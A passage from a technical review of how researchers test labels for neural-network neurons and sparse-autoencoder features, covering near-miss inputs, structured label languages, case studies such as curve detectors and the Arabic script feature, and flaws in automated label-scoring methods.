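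Templates are a faster way to produce near-misses. Linguists wrote grammar templates for *BLiMP*, a program filled them in, and people checked a sample of the results against their own judgement. But *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that many of the sentences have similar structures and implausible meanings. If a feature does not fire on a strange sentence, the strangeness may be the reason. Synthetic images have a similar problem. A researcher can render an object and change only its angle or colour, but a network trained on photographs may react to the artificial look of the picture. In both cases it helps to add a matched positive, which is an equally artificial input that has the concept. A unit's failure to fire on the near-miss supports the label only if the unit fires on the matched positive.

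Editing one word in a real sentence avoids most of this strangeness, but the edit often changes more than one property of the sentence. "Halt" is rarer and more formal than "stop". Changing "can't stop" to "won't stop" suggests refusal instead of inability. Testing several substitutes, such as "halt", "quit" and "cease", is better than testing one because they are less likely to all have the same side effect. In a model that processes text from left to right, the edit must also be at or before the token where the researcher measures the activation, because later words can't affect it.

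EleutherAI suggests automating such edits by swapping activating words for synonyms, or by having a language model fill in blanks in the surrounding text. Gardner and colleagues are sceptical of automatic edits when the aim is to change the right answer. A program usually has to be able to recognise a concept to remove it reliably from a text.

Another option is to retrieve similar texts from a large collection. These are natural, but they differ from the original in many ways. McLure and colleagues showed that a program could find its own near-misses by looking for stored examples that resembled a new one but belonged to a different category. In a test on map features such as bays and straits, this raised the program's best accuracy from 62% to 77%. But people had supplied the program's category names, whereas a researcher testing a feature has none and may take the feature's inactivity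 as a sign that the concept is absent.

That assumption can fail. Tian and colleagues describe how a general "math" feature can fail to fire on algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature fires instead. An algebra passage would then look like a near-miss for "math", although it is math and the feature missed it. The harder negatives in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* could include such passages, since they only had to be passages where the feature did not fire and a similar one did. Some of the drop in scores may therefore come from gaps in the features rather than from overly broad labels.

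Language models can write test inputs in bulk. For *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories on 1,000 subjects. Two whole stories are bound to differ in more than the intended contrast, so these pairs are much looser than "don't stop" and "don't halt". Models may also include the concept they were asked to leave out. For example, a model asked for a passage about singing without any idea of carrying on might write "she sang until morning". EleutherAI warned in 2024 that models were not good at writing text that almost contains a concept. Newer models are probably better, but someone who has not seen the activations should still check that the concept is absent.

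Huang and colleagues generated test sentences with GPT-3.5, checked them, and found more than 95% valid. Most of the errors involved labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters inside a token. But they had asked it for sentences that contain a concept, which is easier than asking for near-misses.

### Labels too vague to fail

All of these methods assume that someone can tell whether an input fits the label. Huang and colleagues cite a label that GPT-4 wrote for a neuron, "mentions of pizza and related food items". If the neuron fires on "lasagne", a defender of the label can call lasagne a related food. If it doesn't fire on "mozzarella", the defender can reply that the label meant dishes and not ingredients. No near-miss can refute the label because it is too vague to establish what would count against it.

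Huang and colleagues think the problem lies in natural language itself. Vague, context-dependent words are useful in conversation partly because people can use a small vocabulary for many purposes and clear up misunderstandings as they go. A researcher reading an automatically generated label can't clear up misunderstandings this way. Labels could use a more precise subset of English, but readers would need training to interpret it. Huang and colleagues argue that it may then be better to use an existing formal language, such as a programming language.

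Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, took up the suggestion with a small language designed for labels. It has three basic elements. A *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches all forms of a word, and a *field* matches a category of meaning, such as colours. Labels can combine these in sequence, offer alternatives, make a part optional or require a context such as politics. In this notation, the right label for the "stop" feature would be:

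`([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`

The label "'stop' anywhere" would be just `[:symbol stop:]`. A reader can see at once that the two labels disagree about "can't stop".

Boggust and colleagues tested whether the restriction makes labels less accurate. They had GPT-4o-mini write and score labels for 100 features per layer, from one autoencoder collection for GPT-2 and two for Gemma 2 2B. They report that the structured labels were about as accurate as labels in ordinary English. The evidence is strongest for the test of whether texts written from the label make the feature fire, where the structured labels were no more than 5% worse in all three collections. On each of two other measures, they showed this for only one collection.

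The structured labels were also shorter and more consistent. Their median length was 41 characters, against 139 and 55 for two methods that write labels in English. When GPT-4o-mini labelled the same GPT-2 feature repeatedly from different samples of its firings, the structured labels were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the English methods.

Boggust and colleagues also tested whether the labels helped people find a feature's boundary. They gave 24 AI experts labels for 12 GPT-2 features. For each feature, they asked for three phrases that would activate it and one near-miss that would not. The score was the highest activation on the three phrases minus the activation on the near-miss. On nine of the 12 features, participants did as well or better with structured labels.

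One feature fired on variants of "expected to", but its English label added that the phrase indicates anticipation about future events. One participant therefore offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near-miss, and the feature fired strongly. The structured label contained only the words. Participants also asked more questions about the meaning of the English labels than of the structured ones, which weakens the objection that a formal language needs special training. But the study used features that already had accurate labels of both kinds, so it shows how well people understood correct labels and provides little evidence about whether structured labels are more often correct.

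Short labels can leave out too much. One feature fired strongly on days of the week in full sentences, but its structured label led many participants to write single words such as "Monday", which activated it only slightly. The label language also doesn't specify whether a symbol is case-sensitive. A feature with many unrelated meanings still gets an incoherent list as its label.

The notation also leaves the categories vague. Boggust and colleagues describe a feature that fires on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift. Its label, `[:field musician:]`, wrongly implies that it would fire strongly on "guitarist". A field for pizza-related food would be as unclear about lasagne as the English label is. Before looking at the activations, the researcher has to decide which borderline cases fit, and either write that decision into the label or leave those cases out of the test.

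## What have hand-built tests shown in well-studied cases?

Borderline inputs are less of a problem when a computer can decide whether an input fits the label. In the best-known hand-built tests, researchers mostly chose concepts for which they could draw, calculate or type examples as needed, and they compared the label with specific alternatives.

### Curve detectors

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying ten neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. In *Curve Detectors*, they labelled each neuron a detector of curves at one orientation and split that label into four claims: each neuron responds to curves themselves and not to something that accompanies them; it responds whatever the curve's size, colour or texture; it has no second meaning; and the neurons together cover every orientation.

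They did most of the detailed work on one neuron, 3b:379. When they adjusted images step by step to make it fire as strongly as possible, they always got a curve, even when the procedure also favored variety. But in real photographs, many of its strongest activations came from clocks. To find out what it was responding to, they calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to its activation and turned these contributions into pictures, which showed curves.

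They also used a program to draw curves with different orientations and curvatures. Some of these drawings, which contained no clocks, pushed the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour made little difference.

Cammarata and colleagues also tested whether the neuron responds to any shape with the right orientation, which seemed possible because it responds to curves of many sizes and weakly even to straight edges. They used angles, which have two straight sides and no curve. The neuron responded when one side of the angle lined up with its preferred curve, and it responded most when the whole angle came closest to that curve. When they gradually rounded the corner, the response grew at each step. The neuron therefore responds more strongly to curves than to angles, but the stricter claim that it fires only on curves is false unless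 an angle counts as a poor curve.

Photographs gave a less clear result than drawings. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations, using a fixed number from each band of the neuron's activation range. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves at least 45 degrees off the preferred orientation, and images with no curve. These categories matched different activation levels well. But when the researchers weighted each activation by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves made up only 55% of the weighted total.

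They attribute the rest to noisy images and to faint curves that Cammarata had overlooked but that appeared in the pictures of the neuron's inputs. Those pictures are not conclusive evidence of overlooked curves, because they are built from neurons in the previous layer, some of which detect curves themselves, and so could show a curve where the photograph has none.

The study didn't establish how often the neuron misses a curve. The neuron doesn't activate on about 89% of the dataset, so a few mistakes in sorting those images would make any estimate unreliable. The researchers also didn't test every other shape. They found that barely visible changes in a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations. The neurons also responded more strongly when short lines stuck out at right angles from a curve. The researchers had several possible explanations for this but didn't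 favour any of them.

Later work reused the drawn curves. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers set a network's weights by hand to detect curves, and its neurons responded to the drawings much as the original, trained neurons do. The original neurons covered some orientations poorly, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports sparse-autoencoder features that fill such gaps. The fourth claim therefore holds better for the layer's directions than for its individual neurons.

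### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

Unlike curves, many concepts can appear in forms that look nothing alike. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with text. They took the idea for their comparison from a neuron that neuroscientists had found in a human brain. The neuron responds to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name but, according to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, not to other names.

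CLIP's neuron 244 similarly responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to an image of the word "spider". These forms share almost no colours, shapes or textures, so no single visual cue can explain all three responses. For contrast, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* includes a neuron from InceptionV1, an older model, that responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them.

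All three forms are positive examples, so comparing them can reveal misses but not false alarms. The human neuron did not fire for other names, and the three forms provide no comparable evidence. Neuron 244 also fires on ordinary spiders, which is a false alarm if the label is "Spider-Man" but not if it is "spiders and Spider-Man". Testing the wider label would require near-misses such as other costumed heroes, other crawling animals and words that look like "spider".

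Goh and colleagues tested some other neurons on more than these showpiece examples. They measured responses to images of dictionary words, and hand-labelled more than 1,500 images to plot how content changes with activation for neurons that respond to regions of the world, Donald Trump and mental health. Some neurons behaved differently at medium activations than at strong ones, so even a label that works across photographs, drawings and words may describe only the strongest activations. The researchers also found that CLIP relies so heavily on writing when it classifies a picture that a written label stuck on an object can make the model misidentify the object.

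CLIP is trained on matched images and captions, which encourages it to connect a thing with its name. But Schwettmann (2023, *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers*) found multimodal neurons even where vision and language were learned separately. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*) have since applied sparse autoencoders to CLIP and proposed a measure of whether a unit has a single meaning.

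Templeton and colleagues ran a similar check on their Golden Gate Bridge feature. They took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages and removed any English in brackets. The feature had a higher average activation than any other feature on every sentence. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on activations from text.

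### The Arabic script feature

For their Arabic script feature, Bricken and colleagues replaced human judgement with a formula. Arabic characters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. A program can therefore estimate how much more likely a string *s* is in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole:

score(*s*) = log [ P(*s* | Arabic script) / P(*s*) ]

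A string that is equally common everywhere scores 0. By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the brackets also equals the probability that *s* is Arabic script divided by Arabic script's share of all text. Arabic script is 0.13% of the training tokens, so a string that occurs only in Arabic script has a ratio of 1/0.0013, or about 770, and a score of about 6.6.

A program can score any number of tokens for Arabic script without using the feature's activations, so Bricken and colleagues could test for false alarms and misses on the same ordinary text. When the feature fires, the text is in Arabic script 81% of the time, which is more than 600 times the script's share of the training text. To cover misses as well, they correlated the feature's activation with the score over about 40 million tokens and got 0.74. If both were on-off signals, these figures would mean that the feature fires on about two-thirds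 of Arabic tokens, but this estimate is rough because the activation is graded.

"Arabic script" is a better label for the feature than "the Arabic language", because the feature also fires on Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script. The label "any non-English language" describes the most similar neuron but not the feature.

Some misses occur because the model often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the feature usually fires only on the second. A different feature fires on the first, so the dictionary as a whole covers these characters, but the label "Arabic script" is too broad for this one feature.

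The weak activations, where only a quarter of the tokens are Arabic, are harder to explain. Bricken and colleagues offer three possible explanations but don't say how much each contributes. First, the formula may be wrong, because a line break within an Arabic passage lies outside the Arabic blocks and so counts as a false alarm. Second, the model has only one layer, and weak activations may reflect its uncertainty about the script. Third, the dictionary may be too small, so that some features also respond to concepts that have no feature of their own.

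They also intervened on the feature. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding it at its maximum made the model follow a list of numbers with Arabic text.

It is unclear how far this case extends to larger models. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, lists one labelled "arabic script and symbols" in Gemma 3 27B, a much larger Google model. But a language model wrote that label, and the same formula could easily be used to test it.

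### The code-error feature

Templeton and colleagues reached the label "errors in code" by ruling out narrower and broader labels. They started with a Python function that misspells its second input, `right`, as `rihgt` when adding it to `left`.

| Input | Feature | Label ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| "rihgt" in Python | fires | |
| The same mistake in C and Scheme | fires | errors in Python |
| "rihgt" in an English request for directions | silent | typos |
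| Division by zero | fires | typos in code |
| Asking a function to repeat a message −1 times | fires | typos in code |

The English sentence is a good near-miss because it contains the same misspelling. But besides lacking a bug, it is part of a chat, whereas the published code examples are all command-line sessions in which an error message is likely to come next. So the feature could represent an upcoming error message rather than the bug. A researcher could test this by putting the faulty function in a tutorial or source file where nobody runs it.

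It would also help to name the function's second input `rihgt`, so that the code contains the same odd string but runs correctly. A feature for suspicious variable names should activate on this code, but a feature for errors should not.

Steering helps a little with the first of these doubts. With the feature set to three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for correct code, which either label predicts. But when Templeton and colleagues added an extra command prompt after the faulty code and set the feature to −5 times its maximum, the model rewrote the function without the mistake. This is hard to explain if the feature only anticipates error messages, though they warn that the rewriting depended on details of the prompt.

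Another example in the same paper has better-matched inputs. Templeton and colleagues labelled a different feature "addition" and wrote two short programs. Both define a function `foo` that adds and a function `goo` that multiplies. A third function, `bar`, calls `foo` in the first program and `goo` in the second. The feature fires on `bar` only in the first. The programs differ by one letter, and both contain the plus sign and the word "bar", so the feature can't be responding to either of those. When the researchers forced the feature on while the model read a function that multiplies, the model calculated 1 × 2 as 3 and said that the function returns a sum.

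These small tests show that the features can distinguish particular inputs, but not how often they fire on ordinary text that doesn't fit their labels. To estimate that, Templeton and colleagues relied on Claude 3 Opus's ratings on a four-grade scale and checked some of them themselves.

| Grade | How the label relates to the text where the feature fires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole context |
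| 1 | Related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the context near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

They published detailed results for four features with straightforward labels: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Weaker firings got lower grades for all four, as already described for the bridge, but they were often not random. The transport feature, for example, fires weakly on instructions about which holes to pass a mechanical part through. In a separate comparison, randomly chosen features got better grades than randomly chosen neurons.

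The code-error feature was not among the four. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* asserts that it fires on many things that are not code errors, so a monitor built on it would raise too many false alarms. This is plausible given how the Golden Gate Bridge feature behaves, but the post has no measurements for the code-error feature. The grading method would have been a good way to test the claim.

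### Recent tests with matched inputs

Serbian allows an unusually clean contrast because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. Karne (2026) points out in *One Language, Two Scripts* that the two versions of a sentence share no tokens, so the model receives completely different input for the same words and meaning.

Karne (2026) tested machine-written labels that describe content in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. Under such a label, a feature responds to a meaning. The rival explanation is that it responds to the meaning only in familiar languages and scripts. The test set has 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian in both scripts, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected those that changed the meaning or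 sounded unnatural.

Features of Gemma 3 27B carry a good deal of meaning across languages. For an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, up to 57% of the features active on either were active on both, depending on the layer. For unrelated sentences, the average was 13%.

To test individual labels, Karne kept only features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and discarded those whose labels were about language or spelling. The miss rate is how often one of the remaining features does not fire on another version of the same sentence.

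| Version tested | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Serbian, average of both alphabets | 21.1% | 30.1% |

By the later layer, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. They also missed Cyrillic Serbian more often than Latin Serbian, which a label about meaning cannot explain. Rewording the Serbian sentences raised the miss rate by only one to three points, so the misses come mainly from the language and script. Karne suggests that the model was trained on less text in the forms the features miss.

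But the fourfold gap probably overstates the problem. Karne chose the features because they had fired on English and Russian versions of the sentence, which favors those languages over Serbian. The features missed the original Russian sentences 13% to 17% of the time, and compared with that rate, the gap is closer to twofold. The choice of features doesn't so easily explain the difference between the two Serbian alphabets, since Karne chose them using one sentence in each alphabet.

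A more basic problem is that neither selection step checks whether a feature's label fits the sentence. If a feature labelled "volcanoes" fired by accident on an English sentence about tax and its Russian paraphrase, its failure to fire on the Serbian version would count as a miss, even though the label implies it shouldn't fire there. Another feature might also fire instead in Serbian, as happens with the "al-" prefix in Arabic.

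Karne's sentences all keep the original meaning, so they can't produce false alarms the way a near-miss can. A slightly older study is more useful for examining false alarms. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that indicate whether a model recognises a person, film, city or song. They asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about each entity. They classed an entity as "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest. They scored each feature by the difference between how often it fired on known and unknown entities, then chose the feature whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest.

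The "known" feature fires on "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine", while the "unknown" feature fires on the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". These pairs count against labels such as "film titles" or "Beatles songs". The "unknown" features also fired more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, as expected if the label is right.

The main comparison is less tightly matched than these pairs because it uses different entities in each group, and the known ones are probably more famous and have more familiar names. "Michael Joordan" is an unknown name but also a misspelling, so it can't separate the effect of fame from the effect of a familiar name. A real but obscure player with an ordinary name would be a better test, especially if compared with a famous player whose name is unusual.

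### Why these cases are easier than most

A program that decides whether the concept is present lets a researcher test a label on millions of inputs, but the program can be wrong. Bricken and colleagues wrote one that recognised DNA sequences as strings of the letters A, T, C and G. When it disagreed with their DNA feature, the feature was usually right, because the program rejected sequences with spaces in them. Their program for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, was too broad. It also accepted hexadecimal codes, for which the dictionary has a separate feature. Its correlation with the base64 feature was only 0.38, which a researcher who trusted the program would have taken as a fault in the feature.

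Researchers should choose the rival explanations in advance because they can otherwise change a label to fit each result. When the code-error feature fired on a division by zero, Templeton and colleagues reasonably broadened "typos in code" to "errors in code". Because they had used the division to choose the new label, it could no longer test that label. They also found that the feature fired on other kinds of error, such as writing to a null pointer, but this does not show what else it fires on. A fresh set of near-misses, written after the label was settled, would be stronger evidence. The angles in the curve study come closer to this, since they test a specific alternative to a label that the researchers already held.

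The researchers also picked units that were convenient to study. Bricken and colleagues say they chose features that were easy to analyse, and that most others, such as one for fantasy games, have no simple formula. Templeton and colleagues used code because it allows precise statements about what is correct. Curves are simple to draw, and the neurons that detect them are close enough to the input for researchers to trace their connections back to the pixels.

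One layer after the curve detectors, Cammarata and colleagues found a neuron that they would have misdescribed from their drawings alone. On drawn curves, neuron 4a:406 looks like a detector of upward curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The drawings varied in angle and curvature, so they could not have revealed this. For a concept such as deception, researchers would have no program to draw the stimuli, and people would disagree about many of the near-misses.

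## How do machine-written labels fare on chosen test inputs?

For most features, researchers have one language model write the labels and a second one test them. These tests mostly use random negatives, but labels do noticeably worse when researchers choose the inputs to catch errors.

### One model writes, another predicts

Paulo and colleagues describe Delphi, a widely used software library from EleutherAI. Delphi collects short passages on which a feature fires and marks the activating tokens. A language model then reads the passages and writes a short label. In one EleutherAI example, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the label might be "idioms".

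A second model, the scorer, receives the label and some new texts but none of the activations. It predicts when the feature fires, and the program compares these predictions with the real activations. A weak scorer can make a good label look bad, and Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers do give lower scores. The test has four common versions.

| Method | What the scorer does | Usual negatives |
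|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at every token | Random texts, and the silent tokens in firing texts |
| Detection | Picks out the texts on which the feature fires | Random texts on which the feature doesn't fire |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens are the activating ones | Texts with the wrong tokens marked |
| Generation | Writes new texts that fit the label | None |

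Simulation, the oldest scoring method, has a language model predict activations from the label. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023, when they had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations over all the tokens in the test, so perfect predictions score 1. The test texts usually mix top-activating examples with random ones, which EleutherAI points out favours broad labels. Given the label "the word 'stop'", for example, the scorer would predict firing on every "stop". The label would still score well for a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", because nearly every "stop" in the test would come from the top-activating examples, where one of those words comes first.

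Detection is much cheaper than simulation because the scorer only has to answer yes or no for each text. Paulo and colleagues estimate that testing 100,000 features on 100 texts each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, costs about $590 by detection. Simulation costs $3,600 if the scorer predicts all the activations in a text at once, and $18,700 if it predicts them one at a time. They also argue that a yes or no captures most of what matters, because a feature is inactive on nearly all text. EleutherAI's 2024 version used 50 texts that activated the feature, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random texts that did not.

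Fuzzing checks whether a label picks out the right words as well as the right kind of text. In EleutherAI's version, the negatives are a kind of near-miss, texts on which the feature does fire but with marks on tokens that don't activate it. The scorer almost completely failed to recognise them, and EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard. A label that names the right words but leaves out the required context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

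In generation scoring, a language model writes texts from the label, and the score is the share of them on which the feature fires. If a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't", the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad and scores badly, because the model may write "the bus will stop here". But if the feature fires on every "stop", the label "'stop' after 'don't'" scores well despite being too narrow, because the feature fires on every text written from it. When EleutherAI had a model write ten texts for each of 300 labels, a significant fraction of the labels had no texts that made the feature fire. Either those labels left out necessary context or the model wrote poor examples.

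*SAEExplainer* (2026), which describes a way to train a model to write better labels, gives two examples of labels that failed this test. Neuronpedia labeled one feature as web development instructions, but texts written from that label didn't activate it at all, while texts written from a label about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. The other label was "third-person singular verbs", but the feature fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. These examples were chosen to show the method's strengths, so they don't indicate how common such labels are.

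### Tests that give away the answer

Positives and negatives can also differ in ways unrelated to the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia cuts each text on which a feature fires to 17 tokens around the point of highest activation, so the ninth token is nearly always marked in the positives. It is almost never marked in the negatives, which are texts on which the feature doesn't fire.

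A rule that ignores the label and the text and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark had an accuracy of 97.9%, averaged over positives and negatives. The language models that read the label and the text had an accuracy of 83.8%.

Neuronpedia doesn't record which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software. If the marks in the negatives were at random positions instead, the rule's accuracy would be 88.0%, and it would no longer beat the language models on clearly more than half of the tests. But a second rule, which had an accuracy of 96.9%, only counts the marks, so their positions in the negatives don't affect it.

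This doesn't show that the language models used the shortcut. Only the 16 texts per model where the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer could reveal whether they did, and on those texts the models rarely followed the position. Chen also cut ordinary text at random places and had Jev, a commercial prediction model, simulate 49 features. Jev's predictions correlated with the activations at 0.331 when it had the right labels and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. The labels were therefore informative, but a high fuzzing score could not have established that, because a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

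OpenAI's simulation data has a similar problem. Each neuron's file lists its top-activating texts first. Chen found that predicting activity throughout the first five texts and none in the rest gives a correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, while GPT-4's published simulations, which used the labels, reached 0.160. Chen devised this rule after seeing the data, but it shows how much of the score depends on telling strongly activating texts from random ones. Even a label that is right only about the general topic can help with that.

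### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's neuron labels on inputs chosen to expose errors. They randomly sampled 300 of the labels that should have done best, from the about 1,700 neurons (0.6% of the total) whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. The two models involved are now old, but the test is still one of the clearest demonstrations that a label can have a high score and be wrong much of the time.

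The researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron. To find misses, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence. To find false alarms, they searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fired, then used GPT-3.5, or a program for labels about spelling, to decide whether each string fit the label. They removed invalid or ambiguous sentences and counted any activation above zero as firing.

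Average precision was 0.64, so the neurons failed to fire on about a third of the strings that fitted their labels. Average recall was 0.50, so about half of the firings in the test didn't fit. F1, a score that combines the two as their harmonic mean, averaged 0.56. When the researchers paired the labels with random neurons, F1 was 0.00. GPT-4's labels were therefore far better than arbitrary ones, but still unreliable as predictions. Some of the errors are hard to put down to vague wording:

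| Label | Fires as predicted | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | A sentence about the Declaration of Independence |
| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | A sentence about revamping a website |
| "Most" and words of comparison | "most people" | "the most talented artist" | A sentence about hostility |
| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" | A sentence about twisting a doorknob |

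Among the 300 neurons, simulation scores were barely correlated with F1 (−0.1), so a label that scored 0.95 was no more likely to be accurate than one that scored 0.8. The scores may still predict accuracy across all neurons, because this sample included only high-scoring ones, and a correlation over the whole range can disappear within a narrow part of it.

The earlier example of a neuron labelled "2000 and 2001" that fires only on "2000" shows how a poor label can get a high simulation score. The test's five random texts almost never include "2001", so the label usually gets a perfect score, although its precision is only 0.50. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", a test would need about 3,000 random texts to have a 95% chance of including it once. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing test strings from the label, so about half would contain "2001". Their method works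 only because they look for cases where the label predicts firing and the neuron doesn't fire, however rare those inputs are in ordinary text.

Bills and colleagues claimed only that a label scoring above 0.8 accounted for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every activation above zero. Some of the false alarms may therefore be weak firings that the label was never meant to cover. This difference can't explain the misses, because a neuron that is silent on "Thursday" at a threshold of zero is also silent at any higher threshold. A stricter definition of firing could only lower precision.

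A concept might also be spread over several neurons, and testing them one at a time would then underrate the labels. Huang and colleagues therefore took the neurons whose labels were closest in meaning to a given label and fitted a weighted sum of their activations to predict when that label applied. They did the same with random neurons from one layer.

| Neurons combined | Chosen by label (F1) | Chosen at random (F1) |
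|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Combining neurons helped, but it helped randomly chosen neurons more. With 16 neurons, the labels were hardly any use for choosing which to include. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues changed the neurons' activations and found that the labels were mostly no better than chance at identifying neurons that affected the model's output.

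Labels for sparse-autoencoder features have faults similar to those of neuron labels, though neuron labels may be worse because neurons are often polysemantic. In the LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents*, researchers hand-checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 autoencoder and judged that 38% failed. Some labels were too broad or too narrow, and others were factually wrong. The sample is small, and the 38% includes labels that were correct but unreadable.

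*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more mechanical check, which compared descriptions with regular expressions (exact search patterns for text). About half of the features had almost perfect descriptions, with an F1 of at least 99.5%. The other descriptions were too broad to varying degrees. The researchers attribute this to the problem already seen with "don't stop", where a word appears in the dataset only in the context that the feature needs. They suggest looking for harder negatives or writing synthetic ones.

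### Near-misses from neighbouring features

Harder negatives can come from the dictionary itself. Larger dictionaries often split a broad concept among several narrower features, so texts that activate one can be near-misses for another. EleutherAI looked for such neighbours by comparing decoder directions, which determine what each feature adds to the layer. It took the ten features closest to the tested one and used their top ten examples as negatives in a detection test. Accuracy, averaged over positives and negatives, fell from above 80% to about chance, but rose again with more distant neighbours.

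EleutherAI concluded that the labels weren't specific enough to distinguish very similar texts, but acknowledged a flaw in the test. Similar features often fire on the same text, and EleutherAI didn't remove texts on which the tested feature also fired. Some of the texts labeled as negatives were therefore positives, and the scorer lost points for classifying them correctly.

If a label is perfect but the feature also fires on half of the supposed negatives, the scorer gets every positive right and is marked wrong on half of the negatives, so its measured accuracy is 75%. Overlap alone would reduce a perfect label's accuracy to 50% only if the feature fired on every one of its neighbours' texts. Unless the overlap was nearly total, some of the fall must have come from flaws in the labels or from the scorer's inability to apply them.

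*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) avoids the flaw by accepting a neighbour's text only if the tested feature is silent on it. As described earlier, scores fell on these harder negatives for all eight models. The study tested labels for 100 random features per model, with up to 50 firing texts and up to 50 negatives of each kind. Two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B, took turns writing the labels and predicting from them. Averaged over the eight models, the scores were as follows, with 0.5 for guessing:

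| | Random negatives | Harder negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen writes, Mistral predicts | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral writes, Qwen predicts | 0.76 | 0.68 |

On the harder negatives, the labels lost between 30% and 40% of their advantage over guessing. With random negatives, the scores for a given model differed by 0.02 to 0.06 depending on which language model wrote the labels and which made the predictions. With the harder negatives, they differed by at most 0.02, so an apparent advantage for one combination of language models mostly disappeared.

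This fall is much smaller than EleutherAI's. Removing texts on which both features fire probably explains part of the difference. EleutherAI also used a much larger dictionary, with about 132,000 features for GPT-2 compared with 3,072 in the later study, so the nearest neighbours in the later study were probably less alike. Labels for a large dictionary may therefore score below 0.68 even when the negatives exclude texts on which both features fire.

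Labels can score even worse on the features that researchers are most likely to study. For the 100 features whose removal most harmed GPT-2's predictions, Qwen's labels scored 0.47 on random negatives and 0.41 on harder ones, no better than guessing. With the roles swapped, the scores were 0.67 and 0.63. The study attributes the importance of many such features to a single dominant direction in the activations, which several features reconstruct together. Each training run divides this direction differently, so an individual piece may have no good label.

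### Near-misses from similar sentences

Neighbouring features can supply a near-miss only if the dictionary contains a suitable neighbour. If no similar feature fires on "the bus will stop here", this method may never test whether the "stop" feature needs a negation. Searching for similar sentences avoids that limitation. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for sentences that are similar to those that activate a feature but don't activate it themselves. For "don't stop the music", a useful result would be "the music will stop at ten".

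They found that these close negatives were better at refuting labels and revealed biases in existing labelling methods. Labels tended to be too broad and often ignored a feature's additional meanings. McCann (2026) reviews this work in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* and says that detection has a recall bias. It rewards a label for covering the inputs on which the feature fires but does little to penalise it for covering many others.

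Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also changed how a model writes labels, dividing each label into components instead of using a single phrase. This matters for a polysemantic feature, because a phrase broad enough to cover two unrelated meanings will usually also cover many inputs that don't activate the feature. For example, a feature that fires on chess openings and bread recipes needs two descriptions, because "step-by-step activities" would also cover furniture assembly.

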